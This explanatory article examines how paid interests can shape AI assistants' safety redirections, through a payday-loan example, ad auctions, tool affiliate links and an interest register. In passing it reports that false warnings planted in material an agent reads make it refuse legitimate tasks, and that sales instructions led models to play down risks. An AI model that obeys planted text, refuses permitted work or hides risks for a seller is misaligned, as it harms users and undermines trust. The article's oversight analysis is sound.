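# Commercial steering when AI assistants recommend safer alternatives

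## How a safety redirection can serve a seller

An AI assistant is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude, that answers questions and sometimes acts for its user. When a request looks risky, the assistant often discourages or declines it, citing harm, and recommends something else. This reply is a safety redirection, and the product, service, organisation or person it sends the user to is the destination. Some destinations earn money for someone behind the assistant. Commercial steering is a change in the assistant's recommendations caused by someone's commercial interest, and it can happen in a safety redirection as easily as in a shopping recommendation.

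Several parties may have a commercial interest in which alternative an assistant recommends. The maker trains the model. The operator, which may be the same company, offers the assistant to users and gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, which users normally cannot see. A sponsor pays the maker or the operator for a mention, click, referral or sale.

Suppose a person runs short of money a week before payday and asks an assistant how to get a payday loan, a small loan that falls due with the next wages and usually carries a high fee. The assistant warns that such loans can lead to repeated borrowing and suggests something safer. It might name a credit union (a lender owned by its members), a nonprofit debt counsellor, or a cash-advance app, which pays out part of the next wages early. The app's company pays the assistant's operator for every sign-up, while the credit union and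 the counsellor pay nothing. All three replies look alike on the screen because each gives a warning and then a name.

### Why assistants offer alternatives at all

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a sensitive request or to refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why the company moved away from this. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained on refusals, a question about igniting fireworks material in two wordings. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the blunter one, though the information requested was the same.

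Their replacement, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from worked examples to pick one of three responses: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, or a polite refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its replies, then applies this reward:

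r = h · s

A reply's score is the product of s, which measures how well it keeps to the safety policy, and h, which measures how helpful it is, both between 0 and 1. A reply that severely violates the policy therefore scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful reply scores low. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives. When direct help would break the policy, offering a good alternative is the only way left for the model to score highly.

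The method worked in a human review of replies to prompts about illicit behaviour. Reviewers rated 90% of replies from a version of GPT-5 trained this way as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. The two models differ in many other ways, but a controlled pair that differed only in safety training showed nearly the same gap in helpfulness, 53% to 30%.

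As published, though, the reward favors recommending an alternative and has no term for who profits from it. A grader who does not know about the sign-up fee sees both a credit union and a cash-advance app as constructive suggestions. Yuan and colleagues tested requests about wrongdoing, erotica, hate and private data, so their results do not measure how often assistants redirect borrowers.

Developers can also produce the behaviour without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it writes. It decides when to intervene by checking whether the model's internal state after reading the request points in a direction associated with refusing. It then pushes the reply towards refusal at the start and increasingly towards explanation and alternatives as it goes on. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1, a small open model, the share of replies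 with a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share of alternatives that leaked unsafe content also rose, from 8.6% to 18%. Qwen2.5, which already offered safe alternatives 84.3% of the time, did not improve.

### Where the money can get in

A redirection takes several steps, and a commercial interest can enter at each of them.

A safety redirection begins with a judgement that the request is risky enough to warrant a warning. An operator can move that threshold with instructions in plain English. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on benchmark requests under different system prompts. They used signal detection theory to measure each model's readiness to refuse separately from its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed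 refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, while its ability to tell the requests apart changed much less. Prompts that asked for safe help raised the share of replies giving it from 2.77% to 6.75%. None of these prompts had a commercial purpose, so the experiment shows only that system prompts can move the threshold. But an instruction such as "if you are unsure whether a loan suits the user, suggest a safer product" would look like concern for the user while also sending more people to a partner.

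*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats it as a conflict of interest, even if no harm follows, when a developer controls such thresholds and also profits from keeping users engaged. The same reasoning applies to a developer who profits from referrals. Outsiders can also influence the risk judgement. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, found that false warnings planted in material an AI agent reads can make it hold back from legitimate tasks. Some sellers want fewer warnings instead. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, found that sales instructions led most of the models they tested to deny or play down risks in some conversations.

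The assistant may also name no payday lender, or decline to work out what the loan would cost. Leaving this out can be reasonable, but a user who never learns the loan's fee cannot compare it with whatever the app charges.

The assistant also needs candidates to recommend, which may come from its training, a web search or a tool (an outside service it queries). If the operator connects only a partner's catalogue, the assistant never considers the credit union, however fairly it chooses among the options it has. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, call this total foreclosure. In search results, by contrast, a demoted competitor still appears further down the page.

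A commercial interest can most obviously influence which candidate the assistant chooses, through a system prompt that favours partners or a ranking score that includes commission. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven conflicts between user and company, including an unrequested sponsored alternative, a concealed sponsorship and a harmful loan service offered because it fits the query.

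Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the refusals. About 55% offered help with something else, 39% went on to supply an alternative, and 70% gave an ethical reason for refusing. They also describe the "normative suggestion", an alternative framed as morally better than what the user wanted. The phrase "A more responsible option would be…" can introduce a cash-advance app as easily as a credit union. Such phrasing might carry over to questions about loans, but the percentages will not, because most of the study's prompts were much more extreme.

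Finally, the user gets a link or a sign-up form, or the assistant completes the purchase itself. In the loan example, the sponsor pays at this step. Anything in the earlier steps that makes a sign-up more likely is therefore worth money, and an operator who keeps whichever version of the assistant produces more sign-ups can end up steering users without intending to. The operator won't see this problem in its own figures. *TourMart* (2026) points out that, for travel assistants, a conversion test gives the same signal when a message pushes a customer to a worse match with a higher commission as when it finds a better match.

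### Measuring the influence

To say that an interest changed a recommendation is to make a causal claim, and Qiu and Mei define commercial influence accordingly, as a treatment effect:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

In the loan example, x is the promoted product, the cash-advance app. u stands for the user's preferences, such as wanting the money by Friday, and c for the context, which is the conversation so far. π is the commercial intervention, such as a system-prompt line that favours partners. P(x | …) is the probability that the assistant recommends the app or that the user selects it. The "do" comes from causal inference and means that someone deliberately sets the condition and changes nothing else, as in an experiment. ∅ means no intervention, so the second term is the baseline probability with no commercial interest present. If the assistant recommends the app in 24 of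 100 runs of the same conversation with the partner line, and in 6 of 100 without it, the influence is 18 percentage points.

Under this definition, a payment has no influence if the assistant would have named the app just as often without the deal. The definition depends heavily on this baseline, which is hard to establish. Models give varying answers to the same question, and Qiu and Mei concede that commercial framing and a model's ordinary biases can look the same, since both work through emphasis and omission.

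A safety redirection needs the measure split in two. Write R for the event that the assistant redirects, and suppose that the app comes up only in redirections. The probability of the app is then the probability of a redirection multiplied by the app's share of redirections, P(R) × P(x | R). An intervention can change either factor:

Trigger effect = P(R | do(π), u, c) − P(R | do(∅), u, c)

Destination effect = P(x | R, do(π), u, c) − P(x | R, do(∅), u, c)

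The trigger effect is the change in how often the assistant warns or redirects; the destination effect is the change in where it sends people. Qiu and Mei do not make this split, but it follows from their definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant at baseline redirects in 60 of 100 runs and names the app in 10% of those, which gives the 6 mentions above. With the partner line it redirects in 80 runs and names the app in 30% of them, which gives the 24. Both effects are then 20 percentage points. They combine into the 18-point total as follows:

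0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.18

The left-hand product is the extra redirections at the old share, and the right-hand product is the higher share across all current redirections.

Measuring only one quantity can miss a lot. If redirections rise from 60 to 80 per hundred people while the app's share stays at 10%, checking only the destinations would not reveal a problem, even though the assistant has turned 20 more people away from what they asked for. If an arrangement halves redirections from 60 to 30 and doubles the app's share to 20%, the app still gets 6 mentions, so the total influence is zero. But 30 people have lost a warning, and those who still get one are twice as likely to be directed to the sponsor.

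### Four depths and three sources

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, each working through something harder to observe than the one before. Their "behavioural redirection" covers any nudge towards a next step, so it is broader than a safety redirection.

| Tier | What the intervention changes | In the loan conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | The product named, x | The reply names the partner's app |
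| 2. Content framing | The category or story that stands out, X | The reply presents cash advances in general as the safe way to borrow |
| 3. Behavioural redirection | The user's next step or situation, c′ | The reply ends with a sign-up link |
| 4. Preference shaping | The user's preferences over time, u′ | After several such chats the user thinks of the app whenever money runs short |

The mathematics of framing shows how a seller can gain without a mention:

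P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c), summed over the categories X

The app's probability is the probability that a category becomes prominent multiplied by the app's probability within that category, summed over categories. Anything that makes cash advances more prominent therefore helps the largest cash-advance company, even if the reply names no company. The tiers for behaviour and preferences have the same form, with c′ or u′ in place of X. One reply can work at several tiers at once, and then only the product name is easy to detect. A safety redirection almost inherently works this way, because its warning also frames the choice by favouring one category over another.

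The remedy depends on the source of the influence. If the app's company pays the operator, this is paid advertising, which Qiu and Mei match with disclosure. If the operator owns the app, it is self-preferencing (favouring one's own products over rivals' in a service that others also depend on), which they match with antitrust enforcement. If the app's company has filled the web with pages written to make assistants call the app the safest choice, the problem is outside manipulation and the response is platform security. Disclosure would do little in that case, since the operator may not know about the manipulation. Assistants that carry no advertising are also exposed to it.

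### Why the warning hides the sale

Ordinary advertisements in AI assistants are comparatively easy to recognise. Qiu and Mei report that in May 2026 ChatGPT and Copilot placed ads below the answer and separate from it, and that OpenAI promised ads would not influence the answer, a principle it calls answer independence. When a safety redirection includes a paid destination, however, the paid placement is part of the answer.

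Someone who asks for the best headphones expects sellers to compete and probably has a price in mind. The borrower asked about a loan, so they have no shortlist of cash-advance apps and no reason to be on guard against them. Because the assistant has just called that loan dangerous, the app only needs to look better than the loan, even though the comparison that matters is with the credit union.

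The warning also gives the recommendation authority, because an assistant that advises against something on ethical grounds sounds concerned for the user's welfare. How much this adds to a sponsor's sales is uncertain, since Li and colleagues classified the replies but did not test how users reacted to them. The case is awkward for a reviewer because the warning may be entirely true. Payday loans can be a bad deal and the app may really be cheaper, so a check for factual errors will find none.

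Still, many redirections help. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate different replies to sensitive requests. Participants rated flat refusals lowest, redirections and explained refusals higher, and partial help highest among the replies that stopped short of full compliance. These ratings measure how a reply felt and do not show what happened to users afterward. But an operator who responded to the risk of steering by returning to flat refusals would be giving people replies that they like less and that are less useful to them.

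The sponsor's product can also be the user's best option. Someone who needs a small sum tonight may not have time to join a credit union, and the partner's app may offer the cheapest loan available. Qiu and Mei accept that commercial influence can benefit users, for instance by showing them a relevant product. On their approach, a sponsor's money is tolerable if it helps the user or has no effect, so the operator must know what would have happened without the money and what is good for this borrower. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* is stricter, holding that a conflict of interest breaches the developer's duty of loyalty even when nobody is worse off. On that view, a referral fee should not influence when the assistant warns the user, even if the app is a good deal.

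## Finding out who is paid when an assistant recommends

An operator who wants to keep money from influencing a safety redirection first needs a register of interests that lists every destination the assistant might recommend. For each destination, the register records who pays whom, how much, what event triggers the payment, and who inside the company can change the recommendation.

The event that triggers a payment determines what the payment rewards. A fee per view rewards naming the product, while a fee per sign-up rewards persuading the user to sign up. A fee usually alters an answer through someone who edits the system prompt, connects the tools, sets the ranking or picks the winner of an experiment, so it also matters who can do these things. A salesperson who negotiates fees but can do none of them is a smaller risk than a product manager who has a revenue target and edits the prompt.

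The register also needs a row for what the user asked for. If payday lenders pay the operator, the operator gains from dropping the warning. A register that lists only the safer alternatives would not show this.

### Where the money comes from in late 2026

The best-documented arrangement is an ad shown separately from the answer. Advertisers in ChatGPT pay per view or per click, and *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also have the system optimize for purchases or sign-ups while still paying per click.

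OpenAI chooses among eligible ads with a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the textbook version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, the highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a cash-advance app bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and a credit union bids $3 with a relevance of 0.6. The scores are 2.0 and 1.8, so the app wins and pays 1.8 ÷ 0.4 = $4.50 for the click. With a relevance of 0.7, the credit union would have won despite its lower bid. Whoever sets the relevance scores can therefore decide which ad wins, so they should be listed in the register.

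EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks up possible matches, and uses a specially trained language model to read the chat and suggest ads. This process runs separately from the system that writes the reply. The reply can still make an ad more valuable without mentioning it. For example, a warning about payday loans directly above an ad for a cash-advance app helps sell the app.

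Google and Microsoft place ads in their AI products through advertising campaigns they already sell. Qiu and Mei found that neither company lets advertisers bid separately for a place beside an AI answer. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal, and the company's software decides where the ad runs. This makes it hard for outsiders to estimate what an ad costs in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results.

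Fees on purchases are harder to separate from recommendations. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT and charged the merchant a fee on each sale. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that the fee did not influence which products appeared. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was to improve the user's experience, and a quick checkout may well do so. But it also gave an advantage to merchants who had agreed to pay the fee, so the arrangement could influence which merchant people bought from even if it had no effect on which product they chose.

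The Keyword, a trade site, put OpenAI's fee at 4% and reported that Google charged no extra fee in Gemini or in AI Mode, its conversational search. Retailers balked at OpenAI's fee, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, and OpenAI retired the checkout feature in March 2026. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said instead that it did so because the first version had not been flexible enough. Merchants now use their own checkouts. OpenAI's current help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, lists availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller among the factors that decide the ranking, and no longer mentions checkout. Entries in the register can go out of date within months, so each needs a date.

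A company's own products are easy to leave out of the register because they generate no invoice, but the register can list their profit margin instead of a fee. A company's wider interests can also affect who gets to advertise. According to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026), OpenAI clarified in September 2026 that it may decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. Meta may use conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads across its other services, so it can profit later from a conversation that reveals what someone wants to buy, whatever the assistant recommends.

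Sellers can also bring their own assistants. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users click an ad to start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Walmart put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026). This followed its Instant Checkout trial, in which shoppers bought only about a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's website. Once the host assistant hands the user over, the seller's software can recommend the seller's products, so the register should also list who controls each agent that can take over the conversation.

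### Commissions inside tools

An assistant can pass on paid recommendations without its operator knowing. Many assistants call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them, and some of these tools include paid items in their results. For *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues took a census of MCP servers, the programs that supply these tools, in November 2026. They sent test queries to tools that only read information and checked the results for commission codes and sponsored labels.

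Advertising was rare. Of the 101,363 servers that could be reached and inspected, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of it, and 226 returned ads during the tests. These counts are lower bounds because nearly 160,000 more servers required a login.

The tools' providers had inserted 54% of the 5,163 ads that the researchers tried to trace, and the researchers could not tell who had inserted another 42%. Affiliate links, which earn a commission when someone buys, far outnumbered sponsored placements. About 65% of ad links hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the provider's own site, and only 9.3% of ads carried an explicit sponsored label. Many tools also adapted their ads to the user. Questions asked with the intention to buy brought up substantially different paid links from other questions on the same subject.

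An operator has to ask each tool's provider what it earns and from whom. Blocking software is a poor substitute. EasyList, a standard blocklist for web advertising, matched only 4.5% of the ad links. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach the advertiser, the reason for selection and the link's destination to every paid item. An operator could then fill in part of the register automatically, though those entries would be only as accurate as the providers' reports.

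### Agents that buy

The newest arrangement lets an agent complete the purchase. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a feature that lets the company's personal agents, called dots, pay with a user's card after a security check on each purchase. It is initially available only to Pro subscribers in the United States. Owen (2026), citing CNBC in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*, reports that OpenAI takes no cut at first, although the purchases could eventually bring in revenue. The operator should record OpenAI's cut as zero in the register so that a reviewer can notice if it later changes.

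A seller may be missing from an assistant's recommendations for reasons other than payment. Amazon prevents agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking. An agent that never buys from Amazon may look biased towards a rival when it cannot complete an order there.

### What the companies say they allow

The documented positions differ widely. For companies other than OpenAI, the table mostly follows the official pages that Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026. The Gemini entry also draws on *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026), which reported Google's position in January.

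| Product | Documented commercial feature | Stated position on paid influence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Ads below replies on the Free and Go tiers, billed by view or click | Ads do not influence answers; product results are not ads |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Search and shopping ads above, below and, in some markets, within the summary | Google's existing auction systems rank the ads |
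| Gemini app (Google) | No paid ads documented | No current plans for ads, as of January |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads below the reply, chosen using the whole conversation in the session | Ads are separate from the answer |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Shopping help; chats may inform ads on Meta's other services | No paid placement in replies disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product cards and purchases inside the service | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
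| Claude (Anthropic) | No ads | No advertiser influence on replies and no unsolicited third-party product placements |

These statements are promises about specific products. Anthropic's is the broadest because it rules out both placements inside the reply and ads beside it. Perplexity's covers payment for a place in its listings but not what the company earns when someone buys. A business that builds its own assistant on one of these companies' models makes its own deals, and the model maker's promise about its own app is not evidence about those deals.

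### ChatGPT's advertising rules during 2026

OpenAI published its principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* on 16 January 2026, before it had shown any ads. It promised to keep answers independent of ads, keep conversations private and offer an ad-free paid option. It also said it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The US test began on 9 February with logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers. At that point, OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

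OpenAI soon narrowed the exclusion. In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. In July it specified which kinds of health and financial businesses could advertise. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported the new position on 12 August and counted four rule changes since March.

Under the November policies, OpenAI may approve US advertisers of personal loans case by case, but it disallows ads for credit repair, debt settlement and debt assistance. The borrower in the running example could therefore see ads from an approved lender but not from a nonprofit debt counsellor, if OpenAI counts the counsellor's service as debt assistance. The policies do not mention payday loans or cash advances, so it is unclear how OpenAI would classify the app.

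OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. On 5 May the company opened a self-service system for buying ads and began letting advertisers pay per click. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) puts the company's ad revenue goals at $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Ads reached 31 European countries in late August, a week after OpenAI announced the expansion in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). On 31 August OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year. By then, most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on later outcomes such as purchases. By 21 October ads were running in 89 countries.

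Also on 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* that from January 2027 OpenAI must keep a public repository covering a year of ads, with the advertiser, targeting parameters and reach of each. Outsiders will be able to look up who advertises to borrowers, but not whether a cash-advance company pays a referral fee to the operator of another assistant.

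### Deciding who is too vulnerable for an ad

When OpenAI announced picture ads on 5 October, it described automated guardrails that assess whether a conversation is suitable for advertising. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of the announcement, lists emotionally vulnerable and sensitive conversations among those the guardrails help keep free of ads. OpenAI did not present the guardrails as new. Its November policies exclude conversations that reveal a real person's grief, loneliness, housing instability, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT itself, though a passing reference may not be enough to exclude a conversation.

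This filter makes an advertising decision depend on a safety judgement. An assistant has to recognise that the borrower may be in trouble in order to respond well, and OpenAI's ad system has to recognise much the same thing to decide whether an ad may appear. Conversations that the system classes as vulnerable earn nothing from ads, so raising the threshold so that fewer of them qualify would increase revenue. Nothing in OpenAI's documents suggests that it has adjusted the threshold for this reason, but whoever sets it has a commercial interest that they should declare.

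The filter protects people from a sales pitch when they may be least able to judge one. It also protects advertisers from appearing next to distressing material. The planned outside checks concern this second purpose. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two companies that measure online advertising, are developing pilots with OpenAI to evaluate whether ads appear next to material that suits the brands. A good result would not show how many users in difficulty still see ads.

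Some of those users will be hard to detect, because a person who cannot pay the rent may ask how payday loans work without mentioning that they are short of money. The filter also applies only to ads, so it would not stop a paid recommendation in the answer itself. OpenAI rules out such recommendations for ChatGPT, but another operator could copy the filter, advertise its concern for vulnerable users and still collect a fee for every borrower its assistant sends to a partner.

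A system that recognises distress could also help advertisers target people in distress. The Digital Services Act bans targeting ads with sensitive personal data, but Constantin points out that the ban applies to online platforms and that the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Other laws, including the EU's data protection rules, may still restrict such targeting.

### The trade in addiction-treatment referrals

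Businesses sold referrals of people in distress before AI assistants existed. In the United States during the 2010s, lead generators ran websites and telephone helplines for people seeking addiction treatment, some of which looked like neutral advice services, and sold the enquiries to treatment centres. Brokers also took payments for delivering patients, whose insurance could be worth many thousands of dollars to a clinic. Helpline staff could sincerely encourage callers to get treatment they needed while recommending centres based on who had paid.

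In September 2017 Google stopped selling ads on many US searches for addiction treatment. This cut off an important source of callers for the lead generators, but it also kept reputable clinics from advertising there. The restriction did not cover unpaid search results or ads on other sites, and it did not stop referral payments. In July 2018 Google began accepting ads again from US treatment providers that had passed vetting by LegitScript, a certification company.

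Congress then passed the Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act (EKRA), which became law in October 2018. The act makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay or accept anything of value for referring a patient to a recovery home, a clinical treatment facility or a laboratory. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $200,000. An older anti-kickback law covered only federal health programmes such as Medicare, but EKRA also covers private insurance. Companies may still pay their own employees and contractors for marketing if the pay does not vary with the number of people referred, the number of tests or procedures, or the amount billed.

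In *United States v. Schena* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act (EKRA) can apply to payments to marketers who try to influence the doctors making referrals, so a seller cannot necessarily avoid the law by paying a marketer instead of the doctor. EKRA would also seem to cover an operator that took a fee for each patient its assistant sent to a rehab clinic. But it does not apply to treatment outside health insurance coverage or to loans, so it does not protect a borrower whom an assistant sends to a cash-advance app.

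OpenAI's ad policies address deception in lead generation. An advertiser that passes users to another business must clearly disclose this before collecting their personal information, and must not pose as the provider. Unlike EKRA, this rule allows payment per referral. EKRA's test of whether pay varies with referrals would be useful in the register, since a flat annual partnership fee gives the operator less reason to seek each additional sign-up, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

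### A register for the loan example

Suppose the borrower is talking to an assistant run by a budgeting service. The register below, including its fees, is invented.

| Possible recommendation | Who pays whom | Event | Amount | Who can change the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cash-advance app | App's company pays the operator | Completed sign-up | $40 | Partnerships manager, who drafts the partner line in the system prompt |
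| Operator's own savings plan | User pays the operator | Monthly subscription | $5 margin | Product manager, who chooses which version of the assistant to keep |
| Lender from a comparison tool | Lender pays the tool's provider | Loan application | $15 | Tool's provider, who ranks the lenders; engineer who connected the tool |
| Credit union | No payment | None | $0 | Editor of the list of approved alternatives |
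| Nonprofit debt counsellor | No payment | None | $0 | Editor of the list of approved alternatives |
| Payday lender, as requested | No payment | None | $0 | Safety lead, who sets the threshold for a warning |

A reviewer can use these entries to estimate how much a change to the assistant is worth to the operator. In the earlier invented example, a partner line in the system prompt raised mentions of the app from 6 to 24 per hundred conversations. If one mention in four leads to a sign-up, income from the app rises from $60 to $240 per hundred conversations. At 100,000 conversations a month, the line earns the operator an extra $180,000 a month. That makes it the obvious thing to test first, and someone other than the partnerships manager should approve it.

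The comparison tool is easier to overlook because the operator earns nothing from it, but it can affect the borrower just as much if the provider lists the lenders that pay the highest commissions first. The operator can check for this by asking for the provider's commission terms and comparing them with the order of the results.

Product teams may not know about every deal, so the operator should check the register against its accounts and contracts. A monthly payment from a cash-advance company with no matching row in the register means someone has made a deal the reviewers have not seen. Payments in kind, such as free advertising or a discount on another service, will not appear in the accounts, so the operator has to read the contracts and ask the people who signed them.

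## Checking that the safety reason is real

The register of interests shows which redirections someone profits from. A reviewer then has to find out whether the safety reason would hold up without the money. Five questions help with this, and a sound redirection gets a yes to all of them:

1. Does evidence support the harm at the severity the assistant states?
2. Would the warning appear if no paid alternative existed?
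3. Does the assistant hold the company's own products and its partners' paid products to the same standard?
4. Does the destination reduce the harm that the assistant named?
5. Did the assistant offer a free option, or the option of buying nothing?

### Putting the questions to the payday loan warning

An assistant might tell the borrower that a payday loan "can lead to repeated borrowing" or that it "will trap you in debt". The reviewer should write down the exact claim and look for evidence about people in the borrower's position. The loan's terms establish the fee, but checking a claim about repeated borrowing requires data on how many borrowers renew and how often. Someone who borrows $100 for a $15 fee and renews five times pays $90 in fees over 12 weeks and still owes the $100. That is a serious harm, but it justifies the word "will" only if nearly all borrowers renew repeatedly like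 this, while saying the loan "can" lead to repeated borrowing requires much less evidence.

An experiment that measures the trigger effect can show whether the warning depends on a paid alternative. The reviewer can also check dates. A warning that the operator introduced a year before it signed the partner is less suspicious than one that appeared the same month, although an operator already worried about payday loans might have sought a partner for that reason. Another check is whether the assistant warns about products that are at least as expensive but for which the operator has no alternative to sell. Suppose a bank charges $30 for a $100 overdraft that the customer clears in 14 days. The annual rate is 782%, twice that of a typical payday loan. If the assistant warns about payday loans but not overdrafts, the operator should explain the difference.

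The recommended alternative has to reduce the harm the assistant warned about. If the warning is about cost, a cheaper cash advance app does that. If it is about repeated borrowing, the app may not help, because it takes repayment from the borrower's next wages and may leave them short again. The operator would need evidence that the app's users borrow less often than payday borrowers. Without that evidence, the assistant can still recommend the app as cheaper, but not as a way out of repeated borrowing.

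Sometimes the borrower's best alternative may be something other than a financial product, such as asking the electricity company for a later due date, asking an employer for an advance, or putting off the purchase. The reviewer should check that the assistant makes such an option as easy to act on as the paid one. The assistant fails this check if it shows a sign-up button for the app, then adds "you could also talk to a nonprofit counsellor" and leaves the borrower to find one alone.

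### Comparing the cost of the two loans

To hold two products to the same standard, the reviewer needs a common measure. For the cost of a short loan, the usual one is a simple annual rate:

annual rate = (fee ÷ amount borrowed) × (365 ÷ days)

A payday loan that charges $15 per $100 for 14 days has an annual rate of about 391% (0.15 × 365 ÷ 14). The rate is about 183% (0.05 × 365 ÷ 10) for a cash-advance app that charges $5 per $100 for 10 days. On a $300 loan, the borrower pays $45 in fees to the payday lender or $15 to the app.

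The app is clearly cheaper, and the assistant may say so. But the assistant fails the test if it warns that payday loans are dangerously expensive without mentioning the app's cost. At 183% a year, the app is also very expensive, and the borrower has just learned to avoid high annual rates. A warning that passes would give both costs and say that the app is the cheaper of two expensive ways to borrow.

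A rule that warns about any loan above a fixed rate can still favor the partner, even if the operator calls it neutral, because the choice of rate decides which loans get a warning. At a threshold of 400%, the assistant warns about neither product. At 200% it warns only about the payday loan, and at 100% it warns about both. The safety team may have a good reason for choosing 200%, but it should be able to explain that reason without mentioning the partner and show when it made the choice.

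An operator can also bias the comparison by giving a rate for one product and a fee for the other. "391% a year" sounds far worse than "only $5". Annual rates can mislead too, because the same fee produces a higher rate on a shorter loan. If the borrower repays the same $5 advance after four days, its annual rate is 456%, higher than the payday loan's, although the fee is still a third as large. The assistant should therefore give both the rate and the fee for both products, and include every charge the borrower is likely to pay. If the app adds $3 for an instant transfer, which someone who needs money tonight will probably choose, the advance's annual rate rises from 183% to 292%.

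### When security software blocks a competitor

Makers of security software faced a similar problem long before AI assistants. Their programs warn users about other companies' software and often block it, so those companies can lose customers. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the makers of filtering tools from many lawsuits over blocking material that they or their users consider "otherwise objectionable". Two cases tested whether that protection applies when the maker may have a commercial motive.

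Zango gave people access to videos, games and utilities if they agreed to see advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's program as adware and interfered with it, so Zango sued. In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Kaspersky, holding that Section 230 protected a provider of filtering tools even against claims of unfair business conduct. According to the law firm MSK, the court reasoned that the market would restrain excessive filtering because customers who thought Kaspersky blocked too much could buy a different product.

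That reasoning works less well for an assistant. A Kaspersky customer who wants Zango's videos will notice that they are missing, but the borrower may never discover that the assistant left out a credit union, or that it warns more often than it would without a partner.

Judge Fisher agreed with the result but warned in a separate opinion that the law might let makers of blocking software block whatever they wanted. Fisher suggested that the law could require either good faith or that the blocking match what the user chose. The law firm Cooley reports in *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content* that no court held a maker of such software liable on these grounds for the next ten years.

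Enigma and Malwarebytes were direct competitors in security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's programs. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include software that, in its judgement, users did not seem to like. Its product immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular programs, as Tushnet (2019) recounts in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*. Enigma said its programs were legitimate and posed no threat.

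In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit reversed a district court's dismissal of the case under section 230. It held that the statute's phrase "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a provider blocks for anticompetitive reasons, and that Enigma had alleged enough to continue. Judge Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the statute is broadly worded and contains no such exception. In December 2019 the court amended its opinion and removed broader language against blocking software because of who made it. Tushnet (2020) pointed out that, in the amended opinion, the court still had not defined an anticompetitive motive or said whether a company without market power could have one.

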